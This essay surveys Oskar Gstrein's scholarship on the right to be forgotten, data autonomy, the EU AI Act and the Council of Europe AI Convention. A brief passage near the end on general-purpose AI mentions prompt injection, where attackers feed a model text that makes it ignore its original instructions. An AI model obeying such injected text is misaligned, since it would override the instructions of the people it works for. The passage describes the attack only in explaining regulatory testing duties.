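# Oskar Gstrein on the EU AI Act, human rights and AI governance

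## Gstrein's career and the ideas behind his work

Oskar Josef Gstrein is a legal scholar at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. He writes about data protection, surveillance, digital identity and the regulation of artificial intelligence, mostly in European law and often with co-authors. In much of this work, he judges rules on technology by the standard of human dignity, the principle that every person has a worth the law must respect. He trained in law and philosophy and directs the bachelor's programme in Data Science and Society at Campus Fryslân, the university's interdisciplinary faculty in Leeuwarden.

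Gstrein (2023) signed *Digital Cloud Services and Higher Education*, a draft dated 27 February 2023, as assistant professor of Governance and Innovation. By October 2025 he was an associate professor, the title Ploeger (2025) used in *Our core values must be prioritized when making digital choices*, an interview with him for the University of Groningen's website. In March 2026 his staff page, the University of Groningen's *O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein, Dr*, gave his full title as associate professor of "Human Dignity in the Digital Age". He still held that post on 16 April 2026, when he discussed universities and technology companies in an Austrian video interview (University of Groningen, *Ars Boni 625 Digital Autonomy*, 2026). His staff page of 1 September 2026, the University of Groningen's *prof. dr. O.J. (Oskar Josef) Gstrein*, lists him as professor, with the chair in Data Governance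 and Digital Autonomy. He also belongs to Europol's network of data protection experts and lectures at the Europa-Institut in Saarbrücken.

On both of his staff pages, Gstrein describes his research as the study of how general principles become specific rules for data and technology. For privacy, this means tracing a principle from a human rights treaty to a statute, then to court judgments and regulators' guidelines, and finally to what a company does when somebody complains. The principle can lose or gain something at each step, and much of his criticism concerns who turns it into rules and practice.

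### The European legal background

Two separate bodies make the law he studies. The European Union passes laws that bind all 27 of its member states, and the Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the highest authority on what those laws mean. The Council of Europe, in Strasbourg, is older and has 46 member states. It works through treaties that states choose to join, above all the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. Its other treaties include Convention 108 on data protection (1981) and the Framework Convention on AI (2024).

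The EU's own catalogue of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, has been binding since December 2009. It protects human dignity (Article 1), privacy (Article 7) and personal data (Article 8). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, sets detailed rules for putting Article 8 into practice. An organisation may use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as consent or a public task, and people can demand to see the data it holds about them or have it corrected or erased. The GDPR replaced a 1995 directive, which set goals but let each member state choose how to meet them. As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly in every member state, which should have made data protection more uniform.

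The AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes a risk-based approach, which the European Commission usually presents as four levels:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring and building facial recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet at random.
- High risk. Systems that help decide on jobs, school places, credit or asylum, and AI safety components in many regulated products, are lawful if their makers manage risks, document the system and provide for human oversight.
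- Limited risk. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- Minimal risk. Spam filters, video games and most other software carry no new duties.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have a separate set of obligations.

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, so every EU law must state which treaty articles it is based on. The AI Act is based on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114, the basis for most of the Act, lets the EU align national rules so that the single market works. Article 16 lets the EU protect personal data and is the basis for only a few provisions, chiefly on police use of biometric identification. Neither article gives the EU a general power to protect human dignity, so legislators who want to protect dignity in AI have to do much of it through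 market law. This explains a good deal of what Gstrein later objects to.

### The right to be forgotten

Gstrein has followed the development of the right to be forgotten, from its beginnings to the request form on Google's website, more closely than that of any other principle. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained that a search for his name brought up newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. On 13 May 2014, in the Google Spain judgment, the Court of Justice held that a person in his position can ask the search engine to remove such links if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, excessive or out of date. The right does not apply where the public has a real interest in the person's life.

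The right to be forgotten is narrower than its name suggests. Gstrein (2020) explains in *Right to be Forgotten* that the search engine only removes a web address from the results for a person's name, which lawyers call delisting. The page stays online, and people can still find it with other search terms. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who made the case for digital forgetting in his book *Delete*, had the much broader idea that personal data should disappear with time. Gstrein suspects that the debate is so bitter partly because people confuse the two.

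Gstrein framed the right to be forgotten as a human right in a 2016 German book, *Das Recht auf Vergessenwerden als Menschenrecht* ("The right to be forgotten as a human right"). In its subtitle, he asks whether human dignity has a future in the information age. The 2020 article bases the claim on a 1983 German judgment about a census, in which the Federal Constitutional Court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free personal development. Under this right, people should be able to decide which information about themselves others get. Search engines are relevant because they arrange facts as well as storing them. An old debt that tops every search for a person's name shapes how strangers see that person in a way that the same notice in a newspaper's archive never did.

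*The Cascade Of Decaying Information*, an article on the 2014 judgment, takes a similar position. It calls the right necessary to avoid harm to human dignity, but also proposes a graduated "cascade" that includes less intrusive measures.

Opponents answer that delisting hides lawful reporting, and that if Europe can have links removed worldwide, less liberal governments will want the same power. Gstrein reports this argument from the lawyer Daphne Keller and from free speech organisations. He calls the concern serious but thinks it misses the underlying problem, and he takes it mainly as a reason to insist on institutions that respect the rule of law. This only partly answers the concern, because good courts in Europe don't stop a government elsewhere from copying the power without the safeguards.

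Courts usually picture privacy and expression on a scale, where more of one right means less of the other. Gstrein would replace the scale with a spiral, in which judges may favour privacy in one case and expression in the next, as long as the law as a whole moves towards better protection of human dignity. It is hard to see how a judge would use this idea to choose between the two rights, since both can be defended as protecting dignity.

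Gstrein discusses at length two decisions that Germany's Constitutional Court made in November 2019. In the first, a man who had served his sentence for murder objected that searches for his name led to magazine reports from 1982 and 1983, and he won. In the second, a person objected to links to a television programme about employers who treated staff unfairly, and lost. The court considered what the events still meant to the public after so much time, and it took into account the broadcaster's freedom of expression as well as the search engine's business interests.

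The most contested point was how far a delisting should reach across borders. Google at first removed links only from its European domains, so a user in Paris could still find them on the American version. It later filtered results by the user's location. The French data protection authority, CNIL, thought this was still too weak and fined Google 100,000 euros in 2016, reasoning that a right is meaningless if people can easily get around it. Maciej Szpunar, the court's Advocate General, advised against worldwide delisting because it would interfere with the right to information of people outside the EU and might overwhelm European authorities.

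The Court of Justice largely agreed in Google v CNIL on 24 September 2019. It held that EU law requires delisting across the Union, with measures "seriously discouraging" users from circumventing it, but does not require delisting worldwide. The judges added that national authorities may still order worldwide delisting under their own standards of fundamental rights.

That last step disappointed Gstrein most. He projected that a person might get worldwide delisting in France, a location filter in the Netherlands and a purely national remedy in Germany, all under a regulation that the EU had promoted as uniform. The judgment plainly leaves room for this. Other rulings did not settle the principle either. Nine days later, the same court allowed worldwide removal of insults against an Austrian politician on Facebook. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court had already made Google delist worldwide a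 company that was selling products with stolen trade secrets. Gstrein does not call for worldwide delisting. He doubts that anyone can resolve the right's territorial reach before states agree more closely on what it contains.

That leaves the question in his subtitle, "EU-ropean Data Imperialism, National Privilege, or Universal Human Right?" The charge of imperialism belongs to a wider argument about the Brussels effect, the EU's power to set rules that companies and other states adopt worldwide. Gstrein counters it with laws, bills and court cases in Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Israel, Japan and elsewhere, and estimates that more than a quarter of the world's states have seen considerable developments. The estimate is weaker than it sounds because he counts all 47 states that then belonged to the Council of Europe, almost a quarter of the world's 200 or so, largely on the basis of a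 2018 Strasbourg case that the press won. In Argentina, too, Google and Yahoo won on appeal. The survey does show that courts far from Brussels face the same complaint. He accordingly concludes only that the right "remains complex and evolving", a more modest claim than the title of the 2016 book suggested.

His practical proposals are easier to defend. By 24 October 2019 Google had received about 866,000 requests covering 3.4 million web addresses and had delisted some 45 percent of them. It publishes the totals and some sample cases, but outsiders cannot review individual decisions, and publishers have no say before Google makes them. Gstrein proposes handing the decisions to a public online dispute body that would hear the publisher and also be open to smaller search engines. This would meet the free expression objection better than the spiral does, because the publisher could argue for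 the page. Legislators have left the courts to fill in the details. On the legal site Verfassungsblog (*Posts by Oskar J. Gstrein*), Gstrein described the next landmark judgment, of 8 December 2022, as largely incremental and said it raised more fundamental questions about how the EU governs data.

### Comparing ways to protect privacy

In *How to protect privacy in a datafied society?*, Gstrein and Beaulieu (2022) consider problems too large for delisting, which helps one person with one set of links. Anne Beaulieu, a colleague of Gstrein's at Campus Fryslân, had earlier helped develop a model of "datafication", the turning of objects, relationships and behaviour into data. The model's four layers are the data, the people who work with it, the care they give it (including the laws they apply), and the skills and machines they need. A rule that addresses only one of these layers will probably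 fail.

One of their examples is the "shadow profile". When someone joins WhatsApp and shares an address book, the company also receives the numbers of people who never joined and can infer things about them. Refusing consent does not help a person whose friends have all agreed. The article compares eight approaches with such difficulties in mind.

| Approach | What it protects | Limits that Gstrein and Beaulieu find |
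|---|---|---|
| Privacy as an individual right, with the US Fourth Amendment as the main example | Home, family life and communications against intrusion | Data about a person does not stay inside a physical space |
| Fair Information Practice Principles (US) | A customer's notice and choice before a business collects data | Notices are too long to understand, and refusal can cost too much |
| Data protection (Europe) | Personal data, which nobody may use without a legal basis | It centres on individuals and needs strong, well-funded authorities |
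| Habeas data (Latin America) | Access to records, a response to military dictatorships | Its meaning varies by country, and enforcement is costly |
| Informational self-determination (Germany) | A person's decision about what others may know | Critics call it utopian and hard to enforce |
| Differential privacy | Individuals in a dataset, through random noise added to the answers | It still exposes facts about groups, and fails where accurate individual data is necessary |
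| Contextual integrity, from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum | Flows of information that fit the norms of their setting | Powerful companies may shape the norms |
| Group privacy | Groups that profiling affects | Many groups do not know that they exist, and nobody clearly speaks for them |

Gstrein and Beaulieu do not choose one approach over the others. They suggest that data protection suits enforceable law, while differential privacy could become a standard tool for statistics and contextual integrity could guide the design of systems. They recommend looking for places where the approaches support or obstruct each other. This is sensible, but it partly avoids the hard cases, where two approaches give opposite answers. They go further on contextual integrity, warning that a system built on social norms could give too little weight to the dignity and autonomy of people who disagree with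 the majority. The group problem matters most for the rest of Gstrein's work. Predictive policing, for instance, can harm a whole neighbourhood even if no single resident can identify the data that caused the harm.

The same range of interests shows in the *Handbook on the Politics and Governance of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which Gstrein edited with Andrej Zwitter, a frequent co-author at Campus Fryslân, for Edward Elgar in 2023. The University of Groningen's *Publications*, a list of work by its Data Research Centre, includes several of the chapters. S. Schmuck and the two editors wrote about emerging trends and persistent challenges in the humanitarian sector's use of big data. T. Henne and Gstrein wrote about the "datafied" school and the tension between universal education and students' autonomy. T. F. Blauth asked whether "meaningful human control" is enough of a safeguard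 for autonomous weapons. The book also includes a case study of digital twins, or computer models of real systems, in tourism.

### Data autonomy

Since 2023 Gstrein has grouped much of this under the term data autonomy. In his lecture slides *The changing context of 'Data Autonomy'*, Gstrein (2023) defined it as the ability of individuals and organisations "to make meaningful decisions about their data". He also raised nationalism and economic protectionism as problems with the more familiar term, digital sovereignty. His article *Data Autonomy*, in the *European Foreign Affairs Review*, presents the concept as a values-based framework for a time when corporations own essential cloud infrastructure and states can no longer rely on control of territory.

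Dignity still underlies the concept of data autonomy. The University of Groningen's *Yearbook on Data Autonomy*, of which Gstrein is a lead editor, describes the concept as a way to explore how the design and governance of digital infrastructure can promote human dignity. This definition combines an organisation's autonomy with the dignity of individuals, although the first does not guarantee the second. A university that runs its own servers has gained autonomy as an organisation, but it could still use them to monitor its students.

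Universities are his main test case. In *What is Data Autonomy about, and why do we care?*, Gstrein (2023) writes "No data, no university", and his examples include e-mail, assignments and degree certificates. He told Ploeger that staff at Groningen work in Google Workspace, that the teaching platform Brightspace runs on Amazon's cloud, and that the research system Pure belongs to the publisher Elsevier. His complaint is partly about purpose limitation, the data protection rule that an organisation may use data only for the purpose it collected them for, because academic work can end up as training material for AI models. He is also concerned about the power of technology companies. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) recounts that in 2020 Zoom stopped a guest lecture at New York University about censorship by Zoom and other technology companies.

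That study measured cloud use at universities in Europe and the United States and found that the migration began before the COVID-19 pandemic. French and German universities relied far more on in-house services, which suggests that the dependence is at least partly a choice. Groningen aims for full control over its data by 2030. Gstrein does not think that either Groningen or SURF, the Dutch education IT cooperative, can build everything alone. He told Ploeger that he wants universities to bargain together, use open standards and keep the ability to switch suppliers.

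Gstrein was one of 20 academics who wrote an open letter to Dutch universities in May 2025 about their dependence on large technology companies. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories asked for exit strategies and secure storage for research data, but did not want a sudden break with the companies. A December paper from Utrecht University (2025) found that universities' control over their own systems had declined sharply in recent years. Universities and the Dutch government have since signed a letter of intent to reduce the dependence together, though José van Dijck, a Utrecht professor and co-author of the open letter, warned in Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy* that this will cost money and make systems harder to use. Gstrein has also studied the university sector as a whole in *Enacting Data Autonomy Strategies*, listed among his University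 of Groningen publications.

Scherff, an IT official at Delft University of Technology, is less worried. He or she told Delta, the university's newspaper, that Office 365 is just one of hundreds of programmes and that Microsoft is not "the big bad company". Scherff defines digital sovereignty as control over data and infrastructure plus the freedom to buy or develop software independently. This is close to Gstrein's own test of being able to leave, but Delft can pass that test much more easily because it keeps most of its data in two data centres on campus and never moved it out.

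## Does the AI Act protect human dignity or the single market?

In his main article on this question, *European AI Regulation*, Gstrein (2022) asks whether the EU chose an approach that favours standard-setting and political influence over human dignity and human rights. The article appeared while the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Commission's April 2021 proposal, and he concludes that nobody could yet give a simple yes or no.

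Gstrein explains why the proposal surprised many experts. From 2018 an expert group had advised the Commission on the ethics of AI, and its best-known guidelines listed privacy, human oversight and non-discrimination among seven requirements. People who had seen the GDPR develop from a fundamental right expected a similar law for AI. The Commission instead proposed a law that was mostly about harmonising the single market and included a few bans. Two of its four stated objectives were legal certainty for investors and a market without national fragmentation.

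Gstrein suspects that the EU also hoped to repeat the worldwide success of the GDPR. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that a political power can set global rules if it meets five conditions:

- Market size: companies cannot afford to give up its customers.
- Regulatory capacity: it has the expertise and institutions to write and enforce rules.
- Stringent standards: its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
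- Inelastic targets: the rules attach to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers.
- Non-divisibility: making one product for the whole world costs less than making a separate version for Europe.

Companies then follow the European rules everywhere, even if no other government has agreed to them. Scholars call this the de facto Brussels effect. The de jure effect occurs when other legislatures copy EU law. There is some evidence that the hope of influence abroad affected the AI Act. According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, EU lawmakers cited the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly.

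That doesn't prove they cared less about rights, since a law can protect people and spread abroad at the same time. Gstrein's refusal to choose was reasonable for an unfinished text that drew, as he put it, on potentially too many legal traditions. But he does not say what evidence would settle the question later. His criticisms of particular provisions are more useful, because readers can compare them with the Act the EU adopted in 2024.

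### The draft's weak points and the final Act

The draft banned AI systems that change people's behaviour through subliminal techniques, or that exploit the vulnerabilities of a group, if this causes physical or psychological harm. Gstrein found it hard to tell which systems the Commission meant, and he expected years of uncertainty before the Court of Justice clarified the terms. The final Act is more specific. It also covers deliberately deceptive techniques and adds poverty and similar social or economic circumstances to the vulnerabilities. The harm can now be financial, but it must be "significant", and courts will still have to decide what that means.

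Gstrein objected that the draft banned public authorities from rating people's general trustworthiness but still allowed credit scoring as a high-risk use. He pointed out that Chinese social credit systems depend heavily on private credit scoring and have gradually drawn in more kinds of data. He could imagine something similar in the EU if somebody combined payment data with records of how people use government services online. Legislators partly addressed this by extending the ban to private companies. The ban now covers scores that lead to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, but ordinary credit scoring is still lawful.

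Live facial recognition was the draft's most disputed subject. The Commission proposed to ban police from using it in public places, with exceptions for finding specific victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and tracing suspects of offences that carry at least three years in prison. Gstrein argues that police can search for a missing child in a station only if cameras and software are already there, so airports, metro stations and football stadiums would probably install them permanently. Without strict oversight, the authorities could then use them for other purposes. European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, campaigned for a full ban, but its formal citizens' initiative did not collect enough signatures.

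The final Act keeps the exceptions but narrows them. The sentence threshold for suspects rose to four years, and only offences on a fixed list qualify. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. As in the draft, they also need prior approval from a court or an independent authority, except in urgent cases. A city may still install the cameras, because the ban covers only their live use by police. Identifying people later from recorded footage counts as high-risk, so it is lawful under conditions. Hungary showed how quickly a government can find new uses for such technology in March 2025, when its parliament restricted Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition against minor offences, including attendance at a banned march. Whether the Act forbids this depends partly on how soon after the event the police match the faces.

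Gstrein's fourth concern was that makers of high-risk systems would mostly check their own systems. The draft used the EU's method for certifying products such as lifts and toys, in which the manufacturer documents that the product meets technical standards. Gstrein cites the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who thought this approach put too much trust in providers and left decisions about rights to unelected standards bodies. He also mentions a proposal by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale to treat some AI systems as unlawful until their developers show that they do not discriminate or make unfair decisions.

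Legislators kept self-assessment for most high-risk systems, but they required public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score customers' credit, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using one. People gained a right to complain to an authority and, in many cases, to have a decision explained. But the final text also added exceptions to the high-risk category. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, examines Article 6(3), which removes a system from that category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". A tool that helps officials examine asylum claims is therefore not automatically high-risk, even though the claimant may have a great deal to lose. The provider has to judge how much of the risk comes from the tool rather than from the official's decision.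 Stoyanova finds the exceptions ambiguous enough to undermine the system of risk levels. They illustrate Gstrein's worry about self-assessment better than anything in the draft, although they do not apply to systems that profile people.

Gstrein expected supervision of the AI Act to repeat the GDPR's problems. In 2021, 22 European data protection authorities had complained that their budgets were too small, and they found it complicated to coordinate with each other. The draft would have added national AI supervisors and a European board chaired by the Commission, without making clear how they would work with the data protection authorities. It also put key definitions in annexes that the Commission could amend. Gstrein thought this might weaken democratic control, though he accepted that it made the law more flexible. In the final Act, a member state chairs the board and the definition of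 AI is in the main text. Supervision is still divided among national market authorities, data protection authorities and a new AI Office inside the Commission.

Legislators raised the maximum fine for banned practices from 6 to 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. They lowered the maximum for poor data governance, which the draft had put in the same top bracket, to 3 percent. They thus strengthened the prohibitions while keeping the product-safety method for nearly everything else.

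### European values or European power

A year before the article on AI, Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter asked a similar question about the GDPR in *Extraterritorial application of the GDPR* (2021). The GDPR applies to organisations anywhere in the world if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Gstrein and Zwitter distinguish two ways of spreading such rules. A power-based approach, in which they include the Brussels effect, relies on economic and political weight. In a value-based strategy, states discuss a norm and freely adopt it because they believe in it. The distinction draws on Jürgen Habermas's criticism of Immanuel Kant, whose plan for lasting peace depended on shared interests in trade.

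They worry that market power can spread any standards, whatever their content. China could in principle produce a "Beijing effect" in the same way, and the EU could lower its own standards if its political priorities changed. Human dignity would then be protected only if whoever controlled the market chose to protect it.

They test this on the right to be forgotten and on transfers of personal data to the United States. The Austrian activist Max Schrems twice persuaded the Court of Justice to strike down Commission decisions that had declared American data protection adequate. The second judgment, in July 2020, removed the legal basis on which more than 5,300 companies relied for these transfers. The judges examined American surveillance programmes in detail, but they cannot assess member states' intelligence services in the same way, because the EU treaties leave national security to the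 states. Gstrein and Zwitter also discuss Japan, which obtained its adequacy decision alongside a trade agreement. They doubt that the Commission applies the same standard of rights to every partner when trade is at stake.

Gstrein and Zwitter conclude that the GDPR's reach abroad currently rests on power and does not promote European values sustainably. The Japanese case can also support the opposite view. Japan and South Korea both brought their laws closer to the GDPR to gain better access to the European market, so people there may have better protection because of European power. Gstrein and Zwitter also credit the GDPR with a very positive influence on data protection. They would prefer to rely on Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which had 13 ratifications in September 2021, three years after it opened for signature. They admit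 that power and values overlap in practice, and that one strong state can undermine a sincere discussion at the United Nations. Their strongest argument for treaties is about what lasts, which a few years of experience cannot settle.

### The case for human rights and the objections to it

Gstrein shares with Zwitter a positive case for governing technology through human rights, which readers can piece together from this work. People have human rights regardless of their nationality, status or value as customers. Rights also give courts a reason to overrule governments. After the Second World War, Europe built national, EU and international institutions that could check one another, and Gstrein and Zwitter think this arrangement has worked reasonably well. They would like something similar to develop gradually worldwide. They value this process as much as the laws it produces, because a norm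 that states accept freely should survive a shift in power.

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who defends human rights as a basis for AI governance, answers several common objections, including that human rights are too Western. Gstrein and Zwitter can reply that most of the 145 national privacy and data protection laws in force at the end of 2020 followed the European model, and that many countries had begun to adopt it long before the GDPR applied. This is good evidence that the model appeals to legislators outside Europe, but weaker evidence that they share the beliefs behind it, because access to trade and data flows gave some of them another reason to copy it.

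Another objection is that rights are too individualistic, while AI often harms whole groups. Gstrein takes this seriously and has written about group privacy with Anne Beaulieu. In the 2022 article he refers to proposals by the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Lilian Edwards for public participation, attention to group harms and "citizens' juries". He hopes that broader impact assessments, which also consider ethical and social effects, will lead to more inclusive design. These ideas would supplement individual rights, but most are not yet law.

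The complaint that rights are too abstract is harder to dismiss. Most rights are not absolute. A state may interfere with privacy, for instance, if the interference is proportionate. Stoyanova notes that the same problem affects the AI Act, because a provider judging the risk to fundamental rights must also judge proportionality, which depends heavily on context. Smuha answers that legislators should turn rights into more concrete rules where necessary and enforce them better. That seems right, but it makes detailed legislation such as the AI Act part of a human-rights approach, which weakens the contrast in Gstrein's title.

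Jon Rueda and colleagues objected in 2025 that dignity in particular is too unclear a concept for AI ethics. Gstrein does little to address this problem in his 2022 article. He uses dignity to frame his question and to state his hopes for the final law, but he does not define it there or derive his objections from it. His points about permanent cameras, vague bans and underfunded supervisors would be just as strong without it. Although a defender could say that courts have given other broad terms, such as privacy, a workable meaning over decades of cases, most of that work has yet to be done for dignity in AI.

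### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe has since produced the kind of treaty that Gstrein and Zwitter's argument supports. In 2022 Gstrein noted that a committee in Strasbourg had begun work on binding and non-binding AI agreements, and warned against overlooking it. The resulting Framework Convention on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It obliges states to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 7 requires measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Other articles cover transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

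Under the Convention, if an AI system significantly affects people's human rights, they must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and to complain to an authority. States must also assess risks repeatedly and consider a ban or moratorium on uses that are incompatible with human rights. The Convention itself bans nothing and, unlike the AI Act, has no fixed risk levels.

Stoyanova found that early drafts of the treaty gave people specific rights, including human review of decisions, and applied directly to companies. The negotiators removed both features in the July 2023 draft. Because the talks were confidential, nobody can document which states wanted this. Stoyanova concludes that the level of protection fell, although she argues that abstract obligations need not be weak and that courts could use the treaty's principles to develop human rights law.

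In its final form, the Convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state must also "address" the risks from other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking other measures, which may include voluntary ones. The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international human rights law. Gstrein had pointed out in 2022 that the EU can do little about national security, so the AI Act could not close this gap either.

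According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, 21 parties had signed by 23 October 2026, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The signatories outside Europe included the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Uruguay was the only one from Latin America, and no African state had signed. So far, this is limited support for the idea that free consent can produce universal norms.

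When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Critics had warned during the negotiations that the EU was using the treaty to spread the AI Act's approach. Within the EU, the duty to respect dignity now applies to private companies mainly through the AI Act, a market law whose priorities Gstrein questioned. Norway also declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine opted for "other appropriate measures".

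### The Act's influence abroad

Gstrein thought the AI Act would probably not become as influential as the GDPR, but would be a "globally relevant point of departure" for years. He reasoned that no other power was both strong enough and willing to regulate AI comprehensively within a constitutional system committed to human rights. Brookings likewise predicted a global impact but a limited Brussels effect.

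In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) were somewhat more optimistic and tentatively expected both a de facto and a de jure effect for parts of the EU's rules. In the case they considered most likely, a large American technology company that sells high-risk systems would change them for all its customers. The two forecasts are compatible, since an effect confined to parts of the Act could easily be smaller than that of the GDPR.

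Companies have shown that Bradford's condition of non-divisibility does not always hold for AI. In July 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company that can switch off a service in one region has less reason to redesign it for the whole world.

Other legislatures have borrowed ideas from the Act more readily than its full text. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* cites Chile's as one that has followed the Act to a significant extent. South Korea's law, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI but has no list of banned practices. Vietnam's, which took effect in March 2026, also sorts systems by risk. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and sets no penalties. These laws fit Gstrein's forecast fairly well, though the comparison with the GDPR is slightly unfair to the AI Act. By 2022,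 157 countries had data protection laws, but legislators had been working on them since the German state of Hesse passed the first one in 1970.

*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) considers another way to understand the Act's role, as part of "experimentalist" governance, in which authorities try out provisional rules, compare the results and revise them. On this view, a country that studies the Act and then writes different rules may still have learned from it. This is close to Gstrein's view that the Act's most relevant achievement up to 2022 was enabling a serious public discussion about regulating AI. The experimentalist view also makes the Act's influence harder to measure, because almost any later law could count as evidence of it. The EU has itself begun to revise its rules. In November 2025, before most of the duties for high-risk systems applied, the Commission proposed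 to delay them.

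## General-purpose AI and the proposal to amend the Act

The AI Act that the Commission proposed to amend in 2025 already differed a good deal from the Commission's 2021 draft. The largest addition was a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks and which other companies build into their products. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) explain how this chapter came about and argue that the Act changes how the EU governs technology.

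### Why the risk levels did not fit

The Act assigns a system one of four risk levels based on its purpose. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and a spam filter is not. The model behind ChatGPT can do both jobs, and its developer may never learn which one a customer uses it for. If the law treated such a model as minimal-risk, nobody would have to check it before it entered hundreds of products, but a high-risk label would require the developer to manage the risks of uses it cannot foresee.

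Gstrein and colleagues trace the problem to changes in engineering. Older machine-learning models each learned one task from one labelled dataset and could fail even when the task barely changed. A model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did much worse on similar scans from another. From the early 2010s, developers could adapt a trained model to a new task instead of starting again. The "foundation models" of the 2020s use far more data and computing power. One such model can serve as the base for a wide range of applications, so a bias in it can carry over to all of them.

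OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the Act was already under negotiation, and by January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament responded in June 2023 with a version of the Act that defined foundation models and put more weight on fundamental rights. Kai Zenner, who advised a Christian Democratic member, explained that Parliament wanted to cover the whole value chain, from the developer of a model to the company that sells the final product. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, resisted this approach in the autumn. Parliament, the governments and the Commission reached a compromise on 8 December after a 36-hour session. It dropped the term "foundation model" and put general-purpose models in a separate chapter, Articles 51 to 56, outside the four risk levels.

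### From reactive to proactive governance

Gstrein and colleagues argue that the Act moves from reactive to proactive governance, because elected legislators define the technology and set conditions for it before companies bring it to market. Their clearest example is the Act's 68 definitions, which engineers and companies would otherwise have settled themselves with technical or commercial aims in mind. They also argue that the real issue is whether technical possibility and short-term profit alone should drive innovation, rather than whether the Act stifles it.

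The history of the chapter counts against part of this thesis. Legislators wrote the rules on general-purpose AI two years after the first draft because, as the article itself recounts, ChatGPT had surprised them. The thesis holds better for how the rules work, since a provider has to document a model, and in some cases test it, whether or not it has harmed anyone.

### Duties, thresholds and fines

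The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into a variety of other systems. Gstrein and colleagues find this definition rather general but suspect that legislators chose it for its flexibility. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product based on such a model, such as ChatGPT. The main duties in this chapter of the Act fall on the company that provides the model.

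Under Article 53, every provider has four basic duties:

- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- give technical information to companies that build the model into their own systems
- give documentation to the authorities when they ask for it

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence still need the summary and the copyright policy, but are exempt from the two documentation duties because legislators assumed the information would be public anyway. Gstrein and colleagues think this assumption is largely realistic, since open-source projects such as TensorFlow already keep extensive documentation. They also mention rumours that the exemption was meant to help European companies such as Mistral, a French developer of open models. However, people who can download a model cannot necessarily find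 out how its developer trained or tested it.

The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for risks that come from the most capable models and can spread widely through the products built on them, with serious effects on health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as having at least 10,000 registered business users.

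Gstrein and colleagues do not explain how to calculate the number of operations. Engineers usually estimate it like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes a prediction, plus about four more when the training process corrects the model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text would need about 9 × 10^24, just below it.

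The article contrasts this "overly precise" number with the vague criteria around it. Its authors had the impression that legislators at some point stopped considering technical details and simply gave the authorities a way to start investigating the biggest models. Although the number measures the effort that went into a model rather than its abilities, a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas dangerous abilities may become apparent only in tests.

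Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Gstrein and colleagues expect "prompt injection" to make this difficult. Attackers feed a model text that makes it ignore its original instructions, and new variants of the attack keep appearing.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is therefore €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

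### Three doubts and the record since 2024

Gstrein and colleagues warned that good rules could frustrate the public if nobody had the staff to enforce them. Under the GDPR, they noted, Ireland's data protection authority drew heavy criticism for its caution towards American companies with subsidiaries there. For general-purpose models, the Act avoids this problem by giving enforcement to the Commission and its new AI Office.

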